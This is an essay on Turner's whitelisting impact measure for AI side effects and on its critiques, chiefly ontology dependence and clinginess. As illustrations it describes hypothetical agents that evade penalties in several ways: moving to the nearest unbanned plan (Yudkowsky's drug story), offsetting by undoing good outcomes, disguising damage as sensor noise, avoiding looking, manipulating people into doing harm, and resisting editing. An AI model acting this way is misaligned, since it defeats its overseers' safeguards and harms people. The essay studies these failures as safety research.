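# Turner's whitelisting impact measure and the objection from ontology dependence

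## Why list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden

Whitelisting is a proposal in AI safety for limiting the damage an AI agent does to its surroundings while carrying out a task. The researcher Alex Turner published it in June 2018, under the screen name TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*. The agent loses points for every change it makes to the objects around it, except for changes on an approved list, the whitelist. The agent therefore needs an ontology, meaning a set of objects and categories into which it divides the world, and it has to recognise those objects correctly. Critics, including Turner himself, soon questioned how far the method could rely on these two requirements.

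Before Turner proposed whitelisting, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem using an agent that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The agent uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to score highly on a reward function, the rule that turns its actions into points. If only moving the box earns points, everything else in the room has a value of zero, so the agent will probably knock the vase over to save even one step.

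A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract points for breaking it. But the agent could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They still thought it was worth looking for a general remedy, because knocking over furniture is bad in both a painting job and a cleaning job. The current state of the room may also already reflect what people prefer, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to hurt than to help.

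Changes of this kind are side effects, which the agent causes although its task did not call for them. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, distinguishes side effects from other effects by whether they were necessary for the task. A vase broken by a robot carrying boxes is a side effect because the robot could easily have gone round it, but the eggs a robot breaks to make an omelette are not, because it has to break them.

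An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world, which the designer subtracts from the task reward. In the notation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, slightly simplified:

total reward = *r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the present state of the world, and *s′* is a baseline state for comparison, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and *β* is the weight given to that distance. The weight determines whether the agent spares the vase but still breaks the eggs. Suppose a detour round the vase reduces the reward by 1 point, an omelette adds 50, and the weighted penalty for either breakage is 10. The agent then takes the detour and still makes the omelette.

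*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reports that most proposals in the literature have this form. Whitelisting does too, with its own choice of *d*. Turner sees the penalty as an extra precaution on top of the reward function, like an off-switch, and does not expect it to make a badly aligned agent safe by itself.

### The plan just outside the ban

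Listing forbidden changes tends to go wrong, even if programmers add new ones as they turn up. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Suppose an AI ranks its possible plans and plan X comes out on top. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty that they think covers it. The AI then searches again. Whatever made X score well probably makes similar plans score well too, so the new top plan is likely to be some X′ that resembles X as closely as it can without triggering the penalty.

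Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it has more options and starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. A slightly smarter AI plans to administer cocaine. The programmers penalise the other prohibited drugs one by one, and the AI looks into researching a new drug that isn't on the list. They penalise the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. They penalise using machines, so it plans to pay humans. Next it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. The programmers penalise that too, and the AI returns to helping with the garbage. Then it becomes capable enough that nobody can edit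 it against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

After each patch, the AI's behaviour looks fine because its current options happen to include nothing attractive that the patches don't cover. The gap in the patches shows only when those options widen again.

Yudkowsky does not hold that every prohibition fails like this. On Arbital he gives three conditions under which to expect it:

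- The AI chooses plans for their consequences, or runs some other search in which blocking one result leads on to a similar one.
- The domain is rich, meaning too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described all the neighbours of a banned plan. Tic-tac-toe is not rich. If the rules of a player's scoring penalise the centre square, one can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is strategically almost the centre.
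- The programmers have no exact specification of what they value. Chess is too complicated for human players to identify the winning moves with certainty, but a chess program has an exact test for a won game, so nobody has to patch its play one ban at a time.

In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano agreed that a system which maximises some quantity minus a few ad hoc penalties looks "totally doomed", so he expected that sensible people would not build one. He saw the happiness story as an argument against giving AIs explicit, directly defined goals, and thought it gave no special support to whitelists.

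A blacklist might also be less brittle than the story suggests. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one after its programmers forbid breaking white vases, then a red one. The post suggests having the robot learn what the patches have in common, ideally well enough to infer "don't imprison small children" from "don't vacuum the cat". One commenter found this plausible for vases, since neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and a ban on breaking vases is simpler than a ban on breaking white ones. Another replied that the simplest rule is sometimes the bad one. For example, if people hand out reward by pressing a button, the simplest account of where reward comes from is the button. The post's author later wrote that they no longer agreed with it, but didn't explain which parts.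 So a learned blacklist may generalise as its makers hope, but this isn't guaranteed.

Yudkowsky concludes that AIs should work inside conservative categories of actively whitelisted strategies and goals. He warns against having them work in a constantly growing space of all conceivable policies, minus some blacklisted categories.

Turner and Yudkowsky start from the same difficulty, which Turner puts this way: "we just can't enumerate all the bad things that the agent could do". But Yudkowsky would whitelist strategies and goals, while Turner whitelists changes in what the agent believes an object to be. Turner's post also does not use the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy". For both reasons, whitelisting should not be read as an application of Yudkowsky's page. Turner did know Yudkowsky's writing on impact. When a reader asked for an introduction to the long-term problem, Turner named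 "the Arbital page" as the best available, presumably meaning Arbital's *Low impact*. Yudkowsky writes there that a list of dangerous variables is a blacklist, and so more likely to fail if the AI gains the ability to affect new things.

### The case for a whitelist

Turner does not set the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this.

1. An agent that picks plans by their score will make a harmful change whenever the change raises the score and nothing in the score counts against it.
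2. In a rich environment the harmful changes are too many and too various for people to list in advance, and more of them come within reach as the agent grows more capable.
3. Under a blacklist, a harmful change that people forgot to list costs the agent nothing. By premise 1, the agent will make it whenever it helps.
4. Under a whitelist, every change that people did not list costs the agent points, whether or not anyone ever thought of it. That includes the forgotten harmful changes, along with some harmless ones.
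5. People can put together a useful whitelist with modest effort, because they can show the agent examples of acceptable changes and let it collect the entries.
6. Designers are certain to forget something. They should therefore write a whitelist, because there an omission costs opportunities and not safety.

The last step is the one Turner states outright: an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior".

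This is a good argument, mainly because whitelisting requires so little of the designer, who doesn't have to work out which changes are bad or foresee what a more capable agent might think of. If the designer has never heard of some chemical process, it won't be on the whitelist, and the agent is penalized for starting it. Mistakes are also easier to find and fix. Turner suggests that an agent could notice when a single unlisted change is blocking a whole set of otherwise rewarding plans, and ask a human for permission to add it. A gap in a blacklist gives no such warning before the agent does damage.

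A reader pointed out under Turner's post that computer security had already adopted the same policy. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in a 1975 paper, in a passage reproduced in Levchenko (2017), *Principles*. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they trace to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, says that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. A faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse someone who should get in, which people detect quickly, while a faulty exclusion mechanism tends to admit someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

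The parallel supports premises 3 and 4, but it is less close than it appears. A computer checking access to a file already has the file's identity, whereas a robot has to classify what it observes before it can apply any list. The main objection to whitelisting is that this classification can let prohibited plans back in.

### Why not simply measure how much has changed?

A designer could do without lists by penalising the amount of change. Turner calls this state distance and gives the example of the total displacement of particles, measured either from the original state or from the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing. Amodei and colleagues call measuring from the original state "very naive" because an agent with that penalty resists every change, including natural changes and those people make.

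The second version avoids this, but its answer depends on how the designer describes the state. A spinning fan, for example, may count as constant or as constantly changing. Particle displacement isn't specific to Earth, so random events across the universe can outweigh whatever the agent does in the room. Yudkowsky adds in *Low impact* that the atmosphere is chaotic, so almost any action will eventually rearrange the weather. If every plan gets the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer favours one plan over another, and it won't deter the agent from causing a hurricane that serves its goal.

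A distance measure also ignores the direction of a change. Saving a vase that was about to break takes the world as far from the default outcome as breaking a vase that was safe, so the agent gets the same penalty for both. In a passage Turner quotes, Krakovna describes how an agent may respond by offsetting. After it is rewarded for saving the vase, it smashes the vase itself, because that brings the world back to where it would have been without the agent. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the annual death statistics where they were.

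In the 2018 post, Krakovna attributed the offsetting to the symmetry of the distance, but in the revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues attribute it to the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. It can end the penalty by letting the vase break. The researchers tested this in a small grid world with a vase on a conveyor belt, 50 points for taking it off and 20 steps to an episode. With the do-nothing baseline, five of the eight penalties they tried led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. One of the five was asymmetric, penalizing lost options but ignoring gains, so symmetry cannot be the whole explanation. They then changed the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and the offsetting disappeared under all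 eight penalties.

Preventing all offsetting isn't ideal either. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside, so closing the door is desirable offsetting. They want to let an agent undo what it did on the way to its goal, but not the effects the goal was meant to have. In 2021 they knew of no baseline that achieved both.

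Turner wrote that whitelisting has none of the faults of state distance. The claim is easy to follow when it concerns the direction of a change. A whitelist can permit the change from broken vase to vase without permitting the reverse, and a vase that the agent has lifted off a belt is still a vase, so the rescue incurs no penalty that the agent could reduce by undoing it. Krakovna, in the comments, thought this asymmetry was very important but was not convinced that it prevents offsetting. Curing cancer, for example, raises life expectancy and has many other effects. Unless the whitelist covers all the important long-term consequences, the agent can still gain by cancelling the missing ones, and Krakovna thought it would be hard to include them all. Turner answered that the problem arises when the agent is also penalized for whatever the cured patients go on to break, and that it would go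 away if the agent were penalized only for its own effects.

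## How the whitelist penalty works, and whose changes it counts

Anyone who wants to penalise an agent for its own effects and nobody else's first has to say what an effect is. For Turner it is a transition, meaning a change in what the agent believes an object to be. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent divides what it observes into separate objects.
2. For each object, it holds a probability distribution over categories. It might give a shape across the room a probability of 0.5 of being a chair, 0.3 of being a phone and 0.2 of being a computer.
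3. During training, people show the agent acceptable changes, on video for instance, and every transition it sees there goes on the whitelist.
4. Once it is at work, the agent compares its beliefs before and after each action. It loses points in proportion to the probability that has moved along unlisted transitions.

Suppose the agent gives a vase a probability of 0.9 of being intact and 0.1 of being broken. After it bumps the table and looks again, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so 0.8 has moved from vase to broken vase. Unless that transition is on the whitelist, the agent is penalized by 0.8 times the weight of the penalty, or 8 points if the weight is 10. In *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, Rohin Shah, writing as rohinmshah (2018), gives the example of turning a carrot into carrot slices, which incurs no penalty once that transition is on the whitelist.

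With only two categories, any probability that one loses goes to the other. With more categories, an object can lose probability in two and gain it in two others. The designer then needs a rule for matching losses to gains, because some possible matches may be on the whitelist and others not.

The agent can still break the vase if the reward is large enough. In the comments, Krakovna asked how whitelisting compared with a method that Zhang and colleagues published the same year. As Krakovna and colleagues describe that method, the agent may change some features of its environment and has to ask a supervisor about others. Turner replied that Zhang's approach "would do literally anything to prevent unknown effects", whereas a whitelisting agent can accept an unknown effect in return for a large reward. Whether this flexibility helps depends on the reward function, since an agent that gets too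 many points for its task will accept the penalty and do the damage.

Because the penalty depends on the agent's beliefs, a noisy camera can trigger it when nothing has happened. Turner therefore reduces the penalty according to how likely it is that noise caused the shift in belief. Turner points out that an agent might exploit this by damaging the vase gradually, so that its beliefs shift by only 0.01 at each of 80 steps, and passing off each shift as noise to avoid almost all of the penalty. Turner expected this problem to disappear for an advanced agent whose beliefs are accurate enough to make the reduction unnecessary.

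In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski raised another worry, that an agent penalized for changing its beliefs has a reason to learn as little as possible. If it never looks at the vase again, it never finds out that the vase is broken. Turner had noticed this too, but saw it as part of the general problem of getting agents to want to know how the world is. He may be right, but whitelisting makes that problem worse by penalizing the agent for looking.

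### Which changes count as permitted

Each entry on the whitelist allows a change in only one direction, so the list can get long. Shah pointed out that an agent allowed to paint any tile needs separate entries for red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on. Ten colours would require 90 entries, and the demonstrations won't contain them all. The agent could fill the gaps by generalising, but Shah wondered what would then stop an AI that controls traffic lights from generalising "red to green" into "green to red".

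Turner accepted that the agent would probably have to forgo some harmless painting, but allowing all painting has a drawback too. In one of Turner's examples, an agent with a can of blue spray paint must find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal. An ordinary agent may learn to paint red tiles blue. The whitelist discourages this only if "red tile to blue tile" is not on it.

Turner also wrote that the whitelist is "provably closed under transitivity", meaning that if it permits *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, it also permits *a* → *c*. A comment under the post, which repeats much of Shah's newsletter entry word for word, objected that this holds only if the agent can make every transition and doesn't care how difficult it is. Otherwise the agent has to go through *b*, which may be much harder than going straight from *a* to *c*. The commenter added that a designer could easily compute the missing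 entries and add them to the list. Turner conceded the point about difficulty, but maintained that people who accept both steps should not reject the direct change.

Designers probably shouldn't always accept chained entries. Suppose the demonstrations show people felling trees for timber and burning logs in a stove, so the whitelist contains "tree to log" and "log to ash". If the designer adds the chained entry, "tree to ash", the agent can start a forest fire and incur no penalty for the trees, even though people who fell trees and burn logs have not agreed to that.

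Turner regarded categories as a rough approximation anyway, and proposed a version without them. It uses a latent space, a learned space in which each object is a point and similar objects should lie close together. The agent records where each demonstrated change starts and ends. The penalty for a new change from *z₁* to *z₂* is then its distance from the nearest recorded one:

penalty(*z₁*, *z₂*) = minimum over listed changes of [ *d*(*z₁*, *start*) + *d*(*z₂*, *end*) ]

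Here *d* is ordinary straight-line distance. Take a two-dimensional space with a single listed change, from (0, 0) to (1, 0):

| New change | Distance from listed start | Distance from listed end | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) to (1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0) to (0, 3) | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first change is almost the permitted one and gets a small penalty, while the second ends up far from it and gets a large one. Oddly, the third penalty is more than three times the first even though the object has hardly changed, because a tiny step leaves the object almost as far from the permitted endpoint as it was before.

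Turner suggests picturing the listed changes as one-way wormholes. In a space with wormholes one can also walk, and the formula can be repaired to allow for this if the designer lists every "change" that starts and ends at the same point. The formula then gives the smaller of the distance the object moved and its distance from the nearest demonstrated change. The three penalties become 0.3, 3 and 0.01. Direction still matters, since the reverse of the listed change has a penalty of 1 and the listed change has none.

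In a latent space, one demonstration of tile painting would reduce the penalty for other painting jobs, though not to zero. This depends on the space placing similar objects close together, an assumption Turner thought was reasonable but needed further investigation.

### A test in small grid worlds

Turner tested the version with categories in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than 5 by 5 squares. The agents earned points for reaching a goal square quickly, and the reward function neither rewarded nor penalized breaking objects. One agent used plain Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation. The other added the whitelist penalty.

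Turner supplied the object categories and simulated the classifier, the component that assigns each object a probability for each category, so neither agent had to recognise objects. The probability given to an object's true category was drawn at random from a distribution centred on 0.8, and Turner raised its standard deviation in steps from 0 to 0.175. At the highest setting, roughly one reading in twenty gives the true category a probability below 0.5.

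Plain Q-learning broke over 80 vases at every noise level and always reached the goal. The whitelisting agent broke almost none. It also completed every level at moderate noise, but its failures rose with the noise, to about 10 of the 100 levels at the highest setting. So when the simulated classifier became less reliable, the agent mostly missed the goal rather than breaking vases, which is how a whitelist should fail. The experiment shows that the penalty works once something else has sorted the world into the right categories, but it gives no evidence about whether a real classifier could do that sorting.

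### Stopping everybody else as well

In its basic form, the penalty compares beliefs before and after an action and counts changes no matter who caused them. This is a problem when other people are present. If a household breaks a cup every week, and each breakage moves a probability of 0.8, the agent loses 41.6 points a year at a weight of 1. It can avoid this loss by locking the cups in a cupboard, which incurs no penalty because they are still cups.

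Turner called an agent clingy if it prevented other people's effects as well as its own, and admitted that whitelisting agents were clingy. Depending on the size of the penalty, the agent may find it easiest to put every relevant object into some kind of protective stasis before doing its task. Turner thought this might not be a problem if the agent's goals were almost right and the designer scaled the penalty properly.

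Demski considered clinginess the most damning of the failures Turner had listed. A safeguard should at least do no harm when added to an AI that already has the right goals. Whitelisting fails this test because it gives such an AI a reason to reduce the impact of everything in the universe, and perhaps to take over as much of the universe as possible to install impact-reducing measures everywhere.

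Changing the time span of the penalty doesn't help much, as Demski also explained. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent has no incentive to prevent all the vases from falling over after it has finished. If the penalty also covers long-term effects, the agent may try to hold everything still, or offset its own effects, for example by killing a patient it has cured.

Demski also objected to how Turner presented the method. Turner had expressed fair confidence in the post that whitelisting would contribute to AI safety in the short and medium term. Demski feared that a large literature on keeping household robots away from vases would give people a false sense of security about much more capable systems, and could eventually draw funding away from research on existential risk. Demski would not have raised this objection if Turner had presented whitelisting as an interesting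 idea that doesn't work. Turner replied that the post was open about where the method breaks down, and that readers who followed it to that point might come to see how deep the problem goes. Demski later apologised for the tone. Turner's reply was reasonable, since the post described clinginess and included doubts that the method would scale.

Turner could not say what it would take for an agent to be responsible only for its own effects, and called this problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures". In the post, Turner asked when someone can truly say that they didn't start a small forest fire in California. They might light it themselves, persuade someone else to, unintentionally provoke someone into it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with a stranger striking a match. In each case, the fire happens only if they act.

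### Charging the agent only for what it does

An obvious remedy is a do-nothing baseline, which Krakovna suggested in the comments. Turner's post already contained a version of it, which penalizes a transition only after the agent exceeds a quota, the number of times the transition would have occurred without the agent. In the household above, the first 52 broken cups a year would carry no penalty, so the agent would have no reason to lock the cupboard.

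An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues supports the general idea, though their penalties did not use a whitelist. In a small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, two of the three distance measures led the agent to take the sushi away, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. The third measure avoided this only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. With a do-nothing baseline, the agent performed almost perfectly under all three measures.

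But people react to what an agent does. If the agent cooks so well that the household has more guests and breaks 60 cups, the agent is penalized for eight of them and has a reason to use the lock again. Turner's diagnosis was that people want to be free to respond to the agent, not only to do what they would have done without it.

Two weeks after the first post, Turner published a follow-up, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, prompted by Demski's comment. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) awarded the two posts a second prize of $2,500 in the AI Alignment Prize competition and praised the discussion the posts had generated.

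The follow-up runs two simulations for each action in the agent's plan. In the first, the agent follows the plan up to and including that action and then does nothing. In the second, it stops just before the action. The agent is penalized for an effect only if the effect appears in the first simulation, is missing from the second, and also happens at that moment when the agent carries out the whole plan. Because of the last condition, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it isn't penalized for breaking it. The vase would break if the agent stopped after the push, but it doesn't break under the whole plan.

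In Turner's harder case, an agent pushes a vase to one side and a person then decides to break it. The person could not have broken the vase without the push, so the breakage counts against the agent if the penalty compares the outcome with complete inaction. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step can avoid this, provided that the simulations with and without the action both leave out whatever people choose to do afterward. By the time the person breaks the vase, the push has already happened in both simulations, so the breakage cancels out.

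Turner made the demanding assumption that the agent could identify every other agent, predict perfectly what they and the world would do, and start from a good division of the world into objects. The number of simulations the agent must run grows with the length of the plan, but not with the number of people.

One reader objected that delayed effects might escape the penalty, as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks a few steps later. By then, the comparison already includes the vase on the belt, so the agent is penalized only if moving it there was an unlisted change. Leaving that move off the whitelist isn't always an option, since a job in a vase factory may require it. Turner replied that both simulations continue past the action, so the breakage appears in only one of them and the agent is penalized for it once. The original post had not explained this.

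Krakovna and colleagues deal with the same problem in their own penalty by running both states forward with the agent doing nothing and comparing them at every later step, giving less weight to more distant steps. They also found a case where doing nothing is a poor standard. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. None of this covers effects the agent cannot predict, and the reader who raised the conveyor belt noted that such an agent would have an incentive to work through effects that are hard to model.

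The main drawback of Turner's solution is that it rewards manipulation. If the agent is never penalized for what people do, it can get them to do its damage by threatening or paying them, as the AI in Yudkowsky's story planned to. Turner saw a trade-off. Penalizing the agent for everything that follows from its presence gives it a reason to take away people's freedom to act, but penalizing it only for its own actions is safe only if nobody can corrupt the people around it.

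The same reader was not convinced that the first half of this had to be true, because putting people in stasis is itself a large effect, and an agent penalized for human reactions might simply avoid influencing people too much. Turner didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset it. This is especially difficult with a whitelist, because someone who can't leave the house is still a person, so no transition has taken place. Turner also knew of no way to distinguish between a person the agent forces at gunpoint to break a vase and one who decides to break it after something the agent did, at least without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. By the end of the follow-up, Turner was slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids such judgments.

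## The objection from ontology dependence

The case for a whitelist rests on the premise that the measure penalizes every change people did not list, including changes nobody thought of. But the penalty covers only changes from one category of object to another, as the agent classifies them. A harm that the agent doesn't classify as such a change incurs no penalty, however carefully people wrote the list.

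Turner knew this and listed three assumptions behind the method, adding "I am not asserting that these assumptions necessarily hold":

- The agent's observations, or its model of the world, divide into discrete objects. The agent needn't identify a forest, a tree in the forest and the tree's bark all at once, and some things, such as the sky, needn't count as objects at all.
- The ontology describes the vast majority of harmful side effects, directly or indirectly. In the latent-space version, the learned space has to capture most of them, which Turner considered a slightly weaker assumption.
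- The ontology stays in place.

In a comment, Turner described this as relaxing the problem by assuming "a friendly ontology" to find out what difficulties remained. That is a reasonable way to study impact measures, and it led Turner to the problem of clinginess. But anyone who wants to use a whitelist needs the assumptions to be true.

### Harms that change no category

Turner gives the example of an agent that passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive. This erases the data, but the drive is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. Turner called whitelisting "wholly unable" to capture the importance of the information a system holds, and saw no clear way to represent it even in a latent space.

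Turner defends the second assumption by arguing that a harm the ontology misses at first generally leads to penalties later. In the pollution example, an agent might have no category for a river's chemistry, but if it dumps waste there, fish die and trees wither, and those changes are transitions. This helps only if the agent foresees the later changes or is still being penalised when they happen. In the hard drive example, whether a penalty follows depends on what was stored. If the drive held a hospital's prescriptions, patients may fall ill and the agent is penalised for that, but if it held the only copy of a family's photographs, perhaps no object ever changes category as a result.

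A designer could add the category "erased hard drive", but would have to think of erasure beforehand, and then of leaked passwords and forged signatures. An omission from the categories therefore works like an omission from a blacklist, because whatever the designer forgot goes unpenalized. Categories still go much further than a list of forbidden acts, since the single category "broken vase" covers every way of breaking a vase, including ways nobody has imagined. But they require some of the foresight that whitelisting was supposed to make unnecessary.

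A reader of the post raised a more ordinary case, in which the agent drops or throws something, such as a key, where people can't easily get it back. The key is still a key, so the measure has no transition to penalize. Turner had not thought of this case and was inclined to leave it partly to the reward function. He hoped that most concerns about moving objects would disappear as long as the moves caused no unlisted transitions. Moving unshielded people into space, for example, would cause several such transitions.

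Writing the ontology by hand doesn't solve the problem either. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The designers supply all these features in advance, along with a complete model of how actions affect them. The robot sorts the features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about, and leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

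Asking about every feature would be tedious for the user, so the robot first discards any that no optimal plan would change. It then asks one question about a limited number of the rest. For each possible question, it works out how much worse off it could be than if it had asked the best alternative, and it picks the question with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

This method protects only the features the robot starts with. If none of them describes what is on a hard drive, the robot can't ask whether it may erase the drive, and nothing stops it from doing so. Turner objected that the method requires a complete enumeration of side effects, and asked how such an agent would know, outside a toy world, whether a door counts as open when it is unlocked but closed, or slightly ajar. The question is fair, but a whitelisting agent has to make the same judgment.

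### Finding the categories inside the agent

If a robot has a separate object detector, its designers can treat the detector's output as its ontology. Rohin Shah, commenting on whitelisting in the Alignment Newsletter, did not want to assume that people can always point to a part of an AI's architecture as its ontology. A neural network that learns to turn camera images directly into movements may behave differently around vases and shards without any component that outputs "vase".

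The difficulty predates whitelisting. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an AI whose goal concerns the amount of diamond in the world. Its programmers might know exactly what a diamond is and still not know how to find diamonds inside the AI's model of its environment.

Turner's latent-space version partly answers Shah's objection, because it needs no named categories. But designers still have to find the space and identify the objects in it, and distances in the space have to match what people consider similar. Turner was unsure whether designers would have to hard-code a way of dividing the world into objects. He was also unsure which part of an agent the penalty should be based on if the agent could modify itself.

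A commenter under the post suggested first mapping the AI's model of the world to concepts that people understand, such as objects in space and time. If someone then asked the AI to make money, people could list and score the effects of its plan, such as products sold and customers with less cash. They could also check that the plan had no other effects. The commenter admitted to "shoving most of the problem" into the mapping, and thought researchers should prioritize it. This is probably the right order of work, but it means researchers can't use whitelisting until they solve a harder problem.

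Researchers have since made many attempts at such mappings, often using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses the first network's internal activity using only a few features at a time, in the hope that each feature matches a concept. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that many existing methods do not reliably recover one standard set of features. The same autoencoder, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, can yield very different features, so whitelists based on two such runs might permit different things. The matching may also not be one-to-one even in principle. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that the relation between human concepts and an autoencoder's units can be many-to-many.

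A learned space can come to resemble the human one in some respects. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares image-recognition networks with people's similarity judgments across 1,854 kinds of object. Networks trained to make only coarse distinctions, in one case among eight classes, agreed with people better than networks trained on fine ones. But a whitelist also needs fine distinctions, such as the one between an intact vase and a cracked one, and training for those may make the space match human judgments less well.

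### When the agent redraws its categories

Even if designers find the agent's categories, the agent may not keep them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent replaces its model of the world and its old goal is no longer well defined in the new one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, that model may not refer to atoms at all.

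Turner applies this to an agent whose whitelist discourages it from breaking apart a tiled floor. Later the agent comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles. A tile that it pries loose is still a tile, so it can take up the whole floor without penalty. The new description is accurate, since the floor does consist of tiles, but it leaves out the floor as a single object, which the penalty was meant to protect.

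Yudkowsky's answer to such cases, set out in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default one should value Y as one valued X. Suppose people cared about warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They needn't conclude that nothing is really warm, because the moving particles are the heat. Likewise, the floor is an arrangement of tiles, so the agent should go on sparing that arrangement. Turner had arrived at much the same idea, that an agent should give the same worlds the same scores before and after it changes its ontology, and then found that Yudkowsky had already written about it.

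The principle describes the result people should want, but not how to compute it. Arbital also acknowledges harder cases. If people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, "warmth", they would have to decide what to do on learning that the two are physically unrelated.

De Blanc did propose a procedure in which the agent builds a map that translates each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one, then applies its old goal to the translation. A second map runs the other way, and a program adjusts both until each model, once translated, predicts the other as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split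 the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally impractical for large ontologies.

A whitelist may be harder to translate than a goal of this kind. Turner thought it would be tricky to prove that a whitelist stays the same when the ontology changes, even with the correct mapping, but didn't explain why. One likely reason is that a whitelist scores changes rather than end states. In the old corridor, going from one middle position to the other was a single step that moved a probability of 1. After the translation, it takes two steps that each move about 0.5. If a floor of 400 tiles were affected in the same way, lifting one tile might move only 0.0025 of the agent's belief from "floor" to "broken floor", and an agent that dismisses small shifts as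 noise would ignore each tile lifted.

Designers could avoid the crisis by keeping the original classifier for the penalty only and letting the rest of the agent continue to learn. The penalty would then still treat the floor as a floor. But the safeguard would not improve as the agent became more capable, so the old classifier would increasingly have to classify things it had never seen in training.

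### Recognising a change in an unfamiliar setting

Shah's question about tiles and traffic lights also concerns generalisation, here from the demonstrations used to build the whitelist. Repainting a tile and turning a red light green both change the colour of a surface. They differ in what the colours mean to drivers, which the demonstrations don't show.

Turner conceded that in this case "you might have to bite the paintbucket", and was unsure how big a problem this was. The concession matters little for safety, because an agent that doesn't generalise from its whitelist paints fewer tiles than it could but harms no one.

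The classifier is different because its failures to generalise can be unsafe. It learned its categories from one set of images and has to apply them to whatever the agent meets later, which may differ from those images (distribution shift). Turner claimed that whitelisting was robust in new situations only as long as the objects there "roughly fit" the ontology. Even a familiar kind of object can fail to fit if it looks strange enough.

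Suppose the vase from the earlier example, whose breaking shifts the agent's belief by 0.8 and carries a penalty of 8 points, is in a well-lit kitchen where the agent loses 1 point by taking a detour. The agent walks around it. With the same whitelist and the same detour, the agent breaks an unusually shaped vase that is half covered in packing paper in a dim cellar. The classifier was never sure what this object was, so breaking it shifts the agent's belief by only 0.05. The penalty is 0.5 points, which is less than the agent would lose by taking the detour.

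The allowance for noise makes this worse. A shift of 0.05 in poor light looks just like noise, so the agent may not lose even the half point. Accurate beliefs, which Turner hoped would make the allowance unnecessary, are hardest to guarantee in unfamiliar surroundings.

An agent can also miss a change by looking away. If it sets a vase rolling, looks away and turns back to find shards, it may take them for a new object and so record no object as having changed category. Turner thought existing methods for separating and tracking objects would provide most of what was needed, provided the agent also understood that objects keep interacting when unobserved.

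Tests of models that process both images and text give some idea of how serious these errors are. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) examined almost exactly the question Turner asked about doors, using 404 pairs of video frames that showed an object in two states, such as a door slightly open and fully open. A model had to match descriptions to images, match images to descriptions, and identify the change. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, but it got everything right for only 10.89% of the pairs, where guessing would give 1.56%. When the two frames differed only slightly, its score fell to 3.18%.

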